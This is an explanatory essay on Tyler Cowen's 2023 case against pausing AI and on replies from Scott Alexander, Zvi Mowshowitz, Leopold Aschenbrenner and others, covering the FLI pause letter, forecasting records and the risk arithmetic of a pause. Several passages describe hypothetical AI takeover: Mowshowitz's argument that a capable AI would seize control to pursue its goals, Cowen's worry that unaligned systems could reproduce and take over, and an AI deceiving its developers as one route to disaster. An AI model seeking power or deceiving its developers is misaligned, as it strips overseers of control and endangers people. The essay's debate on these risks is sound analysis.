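# Tyler Cowen's case against pausing AI

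## The March 2023 essay and its argument

Tyler Cowen, an American economist, argues that the United States should go ahead with artificial intelligence even though nobody can foresee where it leads. He is a professor at George Mason University, directs the Mercatus Center (a free-market think tank), and co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution, according to *Tyler Cowen*, a post on the Stanford literary blog The Book Haven. He set out his case in a short essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023.

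Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who see such a risk in AI worry mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and about the stronger systems that might follow. They fear that these systems could pursue goals nobody chose and have enough power to push humans aside. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

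Cowen wrote his essay when excitement about AI was high. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November and released GPT-4, a far more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Within days, users were documenting how they started companies with it, as Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, and Bill Gates was ranking AI with the microprocessor and the internet.

The essay came just before the best-known proposal to pause AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on the night of 28 to 29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared it on a discussion forum at 04:04 on the 29th, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on it by 6:34 that morning, New York time. Cowen's essay therefore does not mention the letter.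 He argued against halting or slowing AI in general, and criticized the letter itself only some days later. In early May The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted the essay with small changes of wording and an editor's introduction that summarized it as the claim that this technology "cannot and will not be stopped".

### The steps

Cowen writes quickly and does not number his points. Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

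1. Most living Americans have known an unusual calm, which rested on two conditions: American hegemony over much of the world, with physical safety at home, and the absence of truly radical technological change. Cowen calls this a bubble "outside of history".
2. The calm is ending. AI is about to finish off the technological condition, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may finish off American hegemony. Americans will then live in what he calls "moving" history, a time of great upheaval for which hardly anyone is prepared.
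3. Nobody foresaw what earlier transforming technologies would bring. That goes for fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. People can forecast the short term, imperfectly, but not the medium or long term, and Cowen exempts neither Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic of the well-known writers on AI risk, nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.
4. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, extinction included. The right attitude is "radical agnosticism", and arguing back against the pessimists on their own terms is a mistake.
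5. Arguing about the future at length makes people gloomier than they should be. Destroying is easier than creating, so anyone can describe a catastrophe in a word ("boom!"), while hardly anyone can describe how a transformed society would hang together. Cowen appeals here to Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper, two thinkers who distrusted attempts to foresee or plan the course of a whole society.
6. Continued stability is not an option, with or without AI.
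7. So the question is no longer whether to go ahead. It is whether "we at least get something for our trouble".
8. AI does offer something. It makes intelligence more freely available, it may help with other existential risks, and it could prolong American leadership. If the United States waits, Cowen expects a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he thinks international agreement is out of reach.
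9. "So we should take the plunge." A civilisation without the confidence to face more intelligence, he adds, might perish anyway.

Steps 3 to 5 are meant to weaken predictions of doom, and steps 6 to 8 make the recommendation. A reader can accept either part without the other. Someone could reject Cowen's agnosticism, put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and still think the United States should go first because somebody else will otherwise. It is also possible to share the agnosticism and see it as a reason for caution, which is roughly the objection behind Scott Alexander's reply, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. In either case, step 5 is weaker than it looks, because it is a hypothesis about why people come to believe in AI risk, and a belief with an unflattering origin can still be true. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who answered the essay passage by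 passage, did not think the hypothesis described him. He worried that power passes to whatever is most intelligent, and he could hardly recall anyone resting the case on how easy destruction is to imagine.

Cowen concedes that AI will cause many bad disruptions, though he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. He also supports "constructive work" on alignment, just as he supports improving any other technology, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, the grant programme he runs.

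Cowen's support for alignment was lukewarm, judging by *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), a talk he gave online to an audience at the University of St Andrews on 15 December 2022. In the passages that New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023) reproduced, he suspected that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do. He also doubted that alignment could work, saying that success with 97 per cent of systems would be phenomenal but that the other 3 per cent could still reproduce and take over. This is fairly definite reasoning about how AI might go wrong, although he would soon urge agnosticism about all such scenarios.

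In the same talk he said he could "see the case for just stopping it" if anyone had a magic wand that stopped AI everywhere, but he objected that nobody has one. His opposition to stopping then rested much more on the limits of what governments can achieve than on the danger being small.

### Growth first, forecasts last

The essay is easier to understand alongside Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). In his summary of the book for Cato Unbound (2019), he argues for two fixed commitments, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. His argument for growth rests on compounding. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. Adding two percentage points to a country's annual growth rate makes its income, after about 55 years, three times what it would otherwise have been.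 Cowen also thinks the well-being of future people counts about as much as that of people now, so gains of this size outweigh most other considerations. Because the future is hard to forecast, he thinks nobody can easily set out to create a particular benefit 37 years from now, let alone 80. He concludes that the best way to help the distant future is to build good institutions, which are useful across many possible futures.

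Mowshowitz reads the essay as *Stubborn Attachments* applied to AI: growth creates value and detailed foresight is hopeless, so we should keep growing. Cowen does not name the book in the essay, but the reading is plausible, and his phrasing elsewhere favours it. He ended the 2019 summary with "economic growth, full steam ahead" and told the St Andrews audience that America should go "full steam ahead on AI".

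But the book does not settle the matter by itself, because the growth it recommends has to be sustainable. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in September 2018, Cowen agreed that how to make civilisation more stable was one of the book's key questions. Earlier drafts contained much more on existential risk. He cut that material because other authors had covered it, but "never repudiated any of the ideas".

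Wiblin then asked about genetic engineering that could redesign human motivation, and the answer is striking next to the 2023 essay. Cowen said most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". Civilisation was on an acceptable path, here came an event possibly bigger than nuclear weapons, and so "probably we should be more worried than cheering". In 2018, that is, he took ignorance about a transforming technology as grounds for worry. What changed by 2023 is the baseline. He no longer thought the acceptable path was available, which puts a great deal of weight on steps 2 and 6. (He was already sceptical of stopping: humanity "can't just slam the brakes on the car", he told Wiblin.)

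### How good is the history?

Smith (2023), an economics writer, praised the essay the day after it appeared but rejected its premise that Americans have lived without radical technological change, saying that such change had been under way for more than a decade. Mowshowitz also disputed this, pointing out that in his own lifetime people had gone from rotary telephones and almost no computers to spending most of the day on screens. He also cited Covid, which upended daily life in March 2020 faster than any historical event he could think of.

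Cowen can answer the example of the internet because he judges technologies by their effect on growth. In the 2018 interview he described growth as coming in spurts, each driven by a general-purpose technology such as fossil fuels combined with machines. The internet and AI had not yet raised the growth rate much, so by his measure the next spurt was still to come. Covid is harder to fit into his argument. It was plainly moving history, and Mowshowitz thinks nearly all the changes it brought were for the worse. That could support Cowen's fear of upheaval with nothing in return, but it also shows that the bubble had burst at least once before AI arrived.

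Cowen's argument depends more on his comparison with the printing press. He credits the press with the scientific and industrial revolutions and admits that it also helped bring the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He says anyone redoing world history would still take it "in a heartbeat", which seems right. Mowshowitz agrees about printing and nearly every other invention of the past ten thousand years, but replies that printing changed society slowly. A European could live an ordinary life between Gutenberg's press, around 1440, and the Reformation in the next century and mostly not notice the change. People had generations to adapt to printing, and the dispute is over whether they will have that long with AI.

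Judging by the historical record also introduces survivorship bias, because only societies that survived their technologies can look back on them. The good record of fire and printing shows that both were survivable and, on balance, well worth having, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a new technology of a different kind could be an exception.

Mowshowitz thinks AI differs in kind from the printing press. The press multiplied what people wrote, and people decided what to do about it. He sees AI as both a tool and a new intelligence that will be stronger and faster than ours, so the usual reason for confidence, that people stay in charge of their inventions, may no longer hold. He also disputes that the past was so unpredictable. Someone who saw the discovery of fire could not have predicted the steam engine, but might well have guessed that humans would harness more of nature,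 multiply and dominate the other animals. The Greeks told much the same story about Prometheus. This is a fair objection to step 3, because people can get the broad direction right without foreseeing the details, and the broad direction was what mattered for the other animals.

According to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Cowen complained that Mowshowitz and Alexander had not answered him with historical analysis. Aschenbrenner tried to provide some. He had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and agreed with a good deal of the essay, including the need to stay ahead of China, but he chose different historical precedents. He argued that AGI would amount to the most powerful weapon ever made, since it could put the equivalent of 100 million of the smartest researchers to work on, say, a bioweapon. He therefore looked to the early Cold War, when stray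 geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems, and drew the lesson that command and control must be reliable. He also cited a much older precedent, *Homo sapiens* wiping out the Neanderthals.

The long historical perspective that Cowen recommends can support different conclusions, depending on which cases one includes. His list omits nuclear weapons, although he told Wiblin that they are "always the number one issue" for him.

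### Boarding the plane

Three days before Cowen's essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers of *The New York Times*, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 per cent. The figure came from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment from future AI. The three writers concluded that society should move "at whatever speed enables us to get this right".

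Cowen uses a version of the plane image without naming a source, replacing the 10 per cent risk with an unknown one. He imagines his readers asking whether anyone would board a plane while in "radical uncertainty" about its chances of landing safely. He answers that the passengers have no solid ground to stay on, because the old stability is over. They will face radical uncertainty whether or not they board, so they may as well get somewhere.

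Mowshowitz would not board the plane, even with 90 per cent confidence in a safe landing. He would work on air travel and build a different plane if told that he had to fly sooner or later. He would "probably get to work on airplane safety" if told that everyone on Earth would eventually have to be on some such plane and might as well take this one now.

This reply seems to me the better of the two as far as the analogy goes, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose the plane has a 10 per cent chance of crashing today, and a year in the hangar would cut that to 5 per cent. Even if everyone has to fly eventually, waiting the year raises the chance of survival by five percentage points. Leaving now makes sense only if waiting would do more harm than that improvement is worth. The fact that everyone must fly eventually doesn't determine when they should leave or in which plane.

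Cowen could respond that nobody knows whether a pause would help. If long-run effects are unforeseeable, so are the long-run effects of delay. That is a serious point, but it is hard to reconcile with his own concessions. He allows that people can forecast the short term, and whether engineers can control the next model is largely a short-term question. He also funds alignment work, which makes sense only if work done now can improve the result. If it can, more time for it has some value. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to rely on the doubts about alignment he voiced at St Andrews, and those doubts make AI sound more dangerous.

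Step 2 has another problem. American hegemony might end through wars that have nothing to do with AI, but the technological calm is ending mainly because of AI itself, the very thing a pause would delay (Cowen mentions biomedicine and sets it aside). So the claim that the calm will end anyway amounts to a claim that somebody will build advanced AI whatever the United States decides, and soon enough that American restraint would achieve little.

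Both critics accept much of that. Mowshowitz had no hope of preventing GPT-5, and Aschenbrenner wrote that "we're taking the plunge alright". But they reject the conclusion that AI development should therefore go ahead at full speed. Aschenbrenner recalled that around 8 March 2020 the German health minister said nothing needed to be done about Covid because it was no worry, and around 10 March said nothing could be done because it was inevitable. In fact, much could be done, and Cowen helped through a fund that gave fast grants for Covid research. For AI, Aschenbrenner wanted a crash programme on alignment and outside testing of new models before release, neither of which requires stasis.

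Cowen is right that AI should not be compared with the quiet of recent decades, and anyone proposing a delay has to say what the world would look like during it. But the end of stability is no reason to think that a fast transition is as safe as a slower one. He needs the other claims in step 8 to support that conclusion: that rivals would use the time and that no agreement could restrain them.

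## Does uncertainty weaken the case for AI risk?

Cowen treats ignorance about the future as a reason to worry less about extinction. People usually treat ignorance as a reason for caution, as when someone who can't identify a mushroom doesn't eat it. Within three days of the essay, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had named Cowen's inference the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. Alexander had seen people reason this way about when advanced AI would arrive. They assumed it was decades away because nobody knew, and then GPT-4 appeared.

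Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent, so he thinks humanity will probably survive. But survival would not make Cowen's argument sound, just as a drunk driver's safe arrival does not show that drunk driving is safe. Alexander then considers three other arguments Cowen might have had in mind, looking for a stronger one.

### Which past cases count?

Cowen may be appealing to base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. The argument would be that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so a claim that AI will do so needs strong evidence, and nobody has strong evidence about something so uncertain. Alexander replies by imagining an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that wouldn't reassure anyone. There is no base rate for alien starships because none has ever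 come, and the same is true of AI above the human level.

People can look for a base rate in past events. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0 per cent. He also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an older one, as *Homo habilis* succeeded *Australopithecus*. Each time, he says, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate of about 100 per cent. Users of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

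Neither count is reliable. Nobody designed *Homo habilis*, and a population that gradually evolves into its successor has not been wiped out by it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not easily destroy all the mice around them. None of the inventions could make its own plans.

If both counts are right, though, Laplace's rule of succession can turn each into an estimate of risk. The rule is a standard way of estimating from a limited run of cases, and it adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record. A hundred harmless inventions then give a risk of about 1 per cent for the next one, while twelve destroyed predecessors out of twelve give about 93 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI belongs with the inventions should weight the two figures accordingly, which gives a risk of roughly 10 per cent. To get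 down to 2 per cent, they would have to be about 99 per cent sure. The low base rate is therefore reassuring only to someone already confident that AI is one more tool, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

### Dividing up the outcomes

Alexander's next version of the argument is closer to Cowen's wording. AI could turn out in very many ways, and extinction is only one of them, so it must be unlikely. This reasoning works only if every outcome on the list is equally specific and equally likely. Alexander applies it to the starship. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion, or settle on Venus, or they might be long dead. With a hundred such possibilities on the list, the chance that they kill everyone comes out at 1 per cent, and with more than two hundred it falls below half a per cent.

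This method can give the same event almost any probability. If the possibilities are "the aliens kill everyone" and "they don't", and each gets equal weight, the chance of death is 1/2. Dividing survival into five cases (the aliens trade, study, preach, settle Venus or drift past dead) lowers it to 1/6, and dividing survival into 99 cases lowers it to 1/100, though nothing about the ship has changed. Listing 99 ways the aliens could kill everyone and only one entry for survival raises it to 99/100. Philosophers call the rule of equal weights the principle of indifference, and the standard objection is that its results depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

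Alexander's own rule has the same weakness. He says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and his example is the nonsense question of whether bloxors are greeblic. But someone could be totally uncertain about each of three statements: AI kills everyone, AI leaves everyone alive and better off, and AI leaves everyone alive and worse off. Under the rule, each would get 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent, though at most one can be true. The 50 per cent comes from dividing the possibilities in two, and someone who is totally uncertain has no reason to choose that division over another.

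It is still fair to ask anyone who thinks extinction is improbable for their reasons, since they are relying on something besides ignorance. The same goes for Alexander's estimate of 33 per cent. In this post he says only that he has thought about the question a lot.

His remaining attempt is the rule that a claim counts as false until somebody proves it. He recalls doctors who found no studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't. This is the least relevant of the three attempts, since Cowen calls existential risk from AI a possibility.

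Cowen calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", and Alexander complains that he never says how distant. It could mean 1 per cent, 33 per cent, or the 5 to 10 per cent that was the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers. Alexander suspects that the phrase lets Cowen sound both open-minded and unworried. Cowen was no more exact in an interview quoted by The Book Haven, where he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world, which a person could say whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

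### Uncertainty without odds

Cowen replied on 30 March in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". Cowen was partly right. Alexander quotes the essay at length, but he jumps from the distant possibilities straight to "So we should take the plunge". He leaves out the passages in between on the end of stability, the benefits of AI and competition with China, which Cowen's recommendation depends on. The fallacy fairly describes how Cowen plays down extinction, but it is a poor summary of why he wants to go ahead. Alexander told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that he had written back, and part of the argument was about whether he had misunderstood the essay.

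Cowen also complained that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as with dice, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for assigning any. If the future of AI is uncertain in Knight's sense, Alexander is asking Cowen for a probability that does not exist. One of Alexander's readers similarly objected that some smart people put the chance of an AI apocalypse at 20 per cent and others at one in a million, and that they share no starting point for calculating it.

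Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, thought differences of this kind caused many misunderstandings about AI risk. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he advised people worried about AI to make claims that people who accept far more Knightian uncertainty can still engage with. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's post took Cowen's main message to be that our civilisation depends on an optimistic attitude to such uncertainty.

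On this reading, Cowen is proposing that when nobody knows the odds, people may go ahead unless others can justify stopping them. This is a good rule for most business and science, where a failure mainly hurts those who took the risk and everyone else learns from it. It works much less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn. Under maximin, a more cautious rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would favor holding back if only going ahead could end in ruin, but Cowen suspects that a society that turns away from AI might perish too, in which case maximin would not favor either choice.

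Knightian uncertainty does not favour either side. If nobody can assign odds to extinction, Cowen also has to give up his claim that it is distant.

### Are bad outcomes the default?

Mowshowitz grants that the details are hard to foresee but thinks they matter much less than Cowen supposes. A novice playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without predicting the moves. His argument starts from an AI that is smarter and faster than people and can copy itself. He argues that somebody will give it an ambitious goal, since people in 2023 were already turning GPT models into agents, programs that pursue tasks on their own. Controlling more of the world helps with almost any ambitious goal, so a system able to take control would do so, and its goals would then shape the future in place of ours. Mowshowitz thinks the Earth suits human beings so well because they have arranged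 it to their liking, with no rival intelligence working against them.

He lists five disagreements with Cowen, and the first three concern prediction:

1. How likely are the specific scenarios, such as an AI that improves itself and wins before anyone knows there is a contest? Mowshowitz thinks them far more likely than Cowen does, though he stops well short of 99 per cent.
2. What about all the other outcomes? Cowen seems to assume that most of them are tolerable. Mowshowitz thinks most are terrible by human standards, and that the good ones require particular things to go right.
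3. Can anyone make useful predictions beyond the short term? Cowen says no, which is why he sees little point in arguing about the details. Mowshowitz says yes, within limits.

The second disagreement matters most. Mowshowitz could concede that every disaster scenario anyone has described is improbable and still expect disaster. He can also argue from Cowen's own agnosticism that if we know nothing about what a powerful AI would want, we have no reason to expect it to want a world with people in it.

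But Mowshowitz is counting possibilities too when he asks readers to consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds. As with the starship, "most" depends on which possibilities are listed. AI companies train systems on human writing and keep the versions that behave as they want, which ought to make tolerable goals much more common than in a random draw, though it does not guarantee them. Mowshowitz expects the safety methods that work on weaker systems to stop working at the worst possible moment. If he is right, the companies' selection gives little protection. His case therefore depends on the technical claim that developers cannot reliably give their intended goals to something more capable than they are. Experiments can help test that claim in a way that the history of printing can't.

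### Nine steps or nine routes

The best argument for Cowen's position is that long chains of argument are unreliable. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the reprinted version of the essay, Cowen (2023) mocks "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". Suppose an argument for doom has nine steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all nine hold is 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent, so a reader could find every step persuasive and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. People also tend to overrate the steps of an argument they have known for years. If each step is really only 60 per cent likely, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

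Eliezer Yudkowsky had just proposed that governments be willing to bomb rogue data centres, which gave Cowen another reason for distrust. He thought that if an argument consistently led to such proposals, its method and premises needed to be re-examined. That is sensible advice about the policy, but it has less force against the claim that AI is dangerous, which people can accept without wanting airstrikes.

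Mowshowitz's picture requires a different calculation. Suppose there are nine independent routes to disaster, such as an AI that deceives its developers, an engineered plague, or a war that automated weapons start, and each has a 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent, which leaves a 37 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Each scenario is "pretty unlikely", as Cowen says, but the combined chance is higher than Alexander's estimate.

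The chain is the better model if disaster requires several separate failures to coincide, while the many-routes model is better if safety requires every powerful system from every developer to behave well year after year. The truth is probably a mixture, because most routes first require somebody to build AI that outdoes people and can act without them. If that step has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and the nine routes give the risk once it has happened, the overall risk falls from 37 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the step has a 90 per cent chance, the overall risk is about 33 per cent.

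The assumption of independence matters as much. If the nine steps all happen or all fail together, the probability of the whole chain is the same as that of any one step, 80 per cent. If the nine routes also happen or fail together, the total risk is only 5 per cent. This reverses which picture gives the higher risk, even though the probability of each step and route is unchanged.

The chain calculation's 13 per cent is only the chance that every step of one particular argument is true. If the fourth step is false, AI might still cause a catastrophe in some other way, so if the argument is valid, 13 per cent is the minimum chance of a catastrophe.

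Even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations, whose well-being Cowen weighs about equally with ours. People routinely pay to reduce smaller risks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that the greatest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept "might be as high as" 2 per cent, in a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten. In a comment that Cowen published as Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo argued that a formal model would add little. He wanted to show that the hypothesis of AI seeking power against its makers' wishes is credible, and thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it further should be a key priority. Justifying more expensive precautions would also require an argument about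 how much they would reduce the danger and what they would cost.

### How the forecasters did

Some evidence now bears on Cowen's claim about prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders overestimated it, but only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take between six and 18 months would have done well.

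Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given that a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

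This supports Cowen's low opinion of forecasters and goes further, since he allowed that people could predict the short term. It does not support radical agnosticism. If progress were simply unpredictable, forecasters should have erred in both directions, but their errors were overwhelmingly in one. Todd blames his early misses partly on doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Forecasters also did well on some questions, with most correctly expecting little effect on GDP and employment by now.

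Todd counts *AI 2027*, a detailed story of a very fast take-off, among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as it described. It predicted the pace of AI better than the superforecasters did, though its complete story is still pretty unlikely. Cowen's essay would have readers dismiss such a specific scenario for that reason.

Todd scored capabilities and revenue, not safety, and a model that solves hard mathematics sooner than expected might still be safe. His results therefore don't change Alexander's 33 per cent. They do support people worried about AI more than they support Cowen, because the speed of AI was uncertain and progress turned out to be faster than expected, leaving less time to prepare. Alexander had accused people of ignoring that possibility.

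## Could a pause work, and whom would it help?

Within days of his essay, Cowen had a concrete proposal to argue against, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key company. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models.

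Cowen answered first on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The permanent pause?* (2023), and then in a Bloomberg column of 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023). In the column, he predicted that a slowdown would accomplish very little and would politicise AI, damage national security and perhaps drive talent away from America's most innovative companies.

### Would six months stay six months?

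Cowen reminded the signatories of an old Washington saying that nothing in politics is as permanent as the temporary. In the column he argued that a short pause might turn into a long one. Even a voluntary pause would attract regulators and Congress, nobody knew what proof would allow work to resume, and the delay could last indefinitely once politicians had polarised the issue. He asked on the blog whether AI might end up with a regulator "as good as the CDC", the public health agency whose handling of Covid many Americans had criticised.

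Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, replied that the pause was meant to be an agreement among companies, not a government programme, and that at most four companies could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months. This is only a partial answer, because the institute did want governments to step in if the companies failed to act. Mowshowitz reprints the sentence in which it said so.

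Mowshowitz also conceded some points to Cowen. The institute wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive, and safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Mowshowitz thought this burden of proof was close to a de facto ban, since no technology with wide social effects could meet it. He would have asked only for certainty that developers could contain a new system and that it posed no existential risk. The institute admitted that the oversight it wanted would take longer than six months to build. The pause would therefore either end before that work was done or have to last longer, and Cowen was right to ask how anyone would decide.

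People worried about AI disagree about how bad a long pause would be. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a man on fire refusing to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is so useful, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. But people can restrict something without forgetting that it is useful, as California did when it made building houses extremely hard.

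### Incumbents, allies and talent

Cowen also predicts that a pause would entrench the incumbents. In Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause*, an excerpt from the column, he imagines a small company that is running an experiment but is not close to having a product. A six-month pause would hurt its prospects, and it might have had the best safety methods or an AI that could help cure cancer.

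This objection does not apply to the letter itself, because a small company working below GPT-4's level could have carried on while the leaders would have had to stop. Other critics had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would lose its lead. Mowshowitz expected a pause to hardly affect the lead, because the leading labs could go on collecting data and improving their methods, and a GPT-5 trained six months later would be almost six months better. Cowen's point is stronger against the licensing and audits that might follow, since a large company can spread their costs over far more business.

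He also asked what Israel or Japan would do if their most important ally stopped work. They might build their own models, which would put GPT-like systems in more countries. The institute answered that nobody could catch up in six months. Training a large model takes a lot of money, expertise and specialised equipment, which is why Mowshowitz thought training was the easiest stage to control.

That answer works for six months but not for several years. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in a debate later in 2023, expected governments outside a pause to encourage investment and try to leap ahead. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to work for labs in those countries, perhaps remotely. The talent drain she predicts would be worse than Cowen's, because the researchers who escape the pause would be the ones it is most important to restrain.

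### What would the time be for?

The historian Niall Ferguson quoted another part of the column in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them*. In that passage, Cowen imagines that everyone had suspended the development of social media for six months in 2006 to consider its possible harms. He doubts anyone would have learned much, because those harms were hardly obvious then and people still argue about them.

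A pause would probably not achieve much, and Mowshowitz largely accepts this for AI. He saw the pause as important "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the precedent it would set. His fourth disagreement with Cowen is over whether anyone can stop the race to build advanced AI. Cowen thinks nobody can. Mowshowitz thinks the biggest obstacle to cooperation is often that the parties don't trust each other, so an early success, even on something minor, would make a more serious agreement more likely later. The institute cited the precedent of biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then worked out rules for them at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

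Practice can do harm if the alarm turns out to be false. Aschenbrenner worried that calling for a pause in 2023 was crying wolf and would weaken later warnings. His worry is hard to dismiss because Mowshowitz himself thought the next generation of models was very unlikely to threaten humanity.

Alexander reviewed the 2023 debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Everyone taking part thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one person to argue for a simple six-month pause. Alexander gives two reasons why such a pause could do harm:

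- Chips would keep improving while training stopped. When the pause ended, companies would use all the accumulated computing power at once, and a sudden jump in capability is harder to manage than gradual progress. People in the field call this compute overhang.
- If America paused and China didn't, America would resume from where it had left off, with China closer behind. The same goes for companies, since the most careful ones are the most likely to observe a pause.

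A pause would give alignment researchers more time, but they learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. Cowen had raised a similar point on his blog, asking whether people could really stop AI progress while still improving safety testing. Some participants therefore preferred to wait and use the West's lead to pause just before AI became dangerous. If China were two years behind then, the West could pause for almost two years and still finish first. But perhaps nobody will recognise that moment or know how large the lead is.

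Alexander also considered pausing until governments had set up a regulator. He agreed with Cowen that regulators perform badly, but thought they fail predictably, by blocking good things along with bad ones. The US drug regulator keeps medicines fairly safe, but it causes long delays and lets few new drugs through. Accepting those drawbacks makes little sense to prevent more spam, but much more sense to prevent extinction.

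Alexander ended up willing to consider a pause, a strong one if other countries joined and otherwise a weaker one that would not put America behind hostile countries. He now put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI, civilisation would more likely than not end or decay badly within a century. This last view resembles Cowen's claim that stability is ending anyway, and Alexander concluded from it that pauses should be short and carefully designed.

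### The China argument in numbers

For Cowen, the main drawback of delay is that China might build the most advanced AI first. Mowshowitz once illustrated this concern with two invented figures, a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe if America builds it first and a 75 per cent risk if China does. The argument depends on how those two risks compare.

Suppose America is sure to come first if it doesn't pause, so the risk is 50 per cent. A pause would lower the risk from American AI to 40 per cent but give China some chance, *q*, of coming first. The total risk would then be

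0.40 × (1 − *q*) + 0.75 × *q* = 0.40 + 0.35*q*

This is below 50 per cent only if *q* is below 0.10/0.35, or about 29 per cent. If the pause lowered the American risk only to 49 per cent, *q* would have to be below 0.01/0.26, or about 4 per cent. A pause that lowers the risk only slightly is therefore worth having only if it does almost no harm to the American position in the race.

The six-month pause proposed in the letter probably fell into this second category. Even supporters expected little direct benefit, so a small gain for China would have cancelled it. They also expected China to gain very little, so the net effect would have been close to zero. This explains why Mowshowitz relied so heavily on the value of practice.

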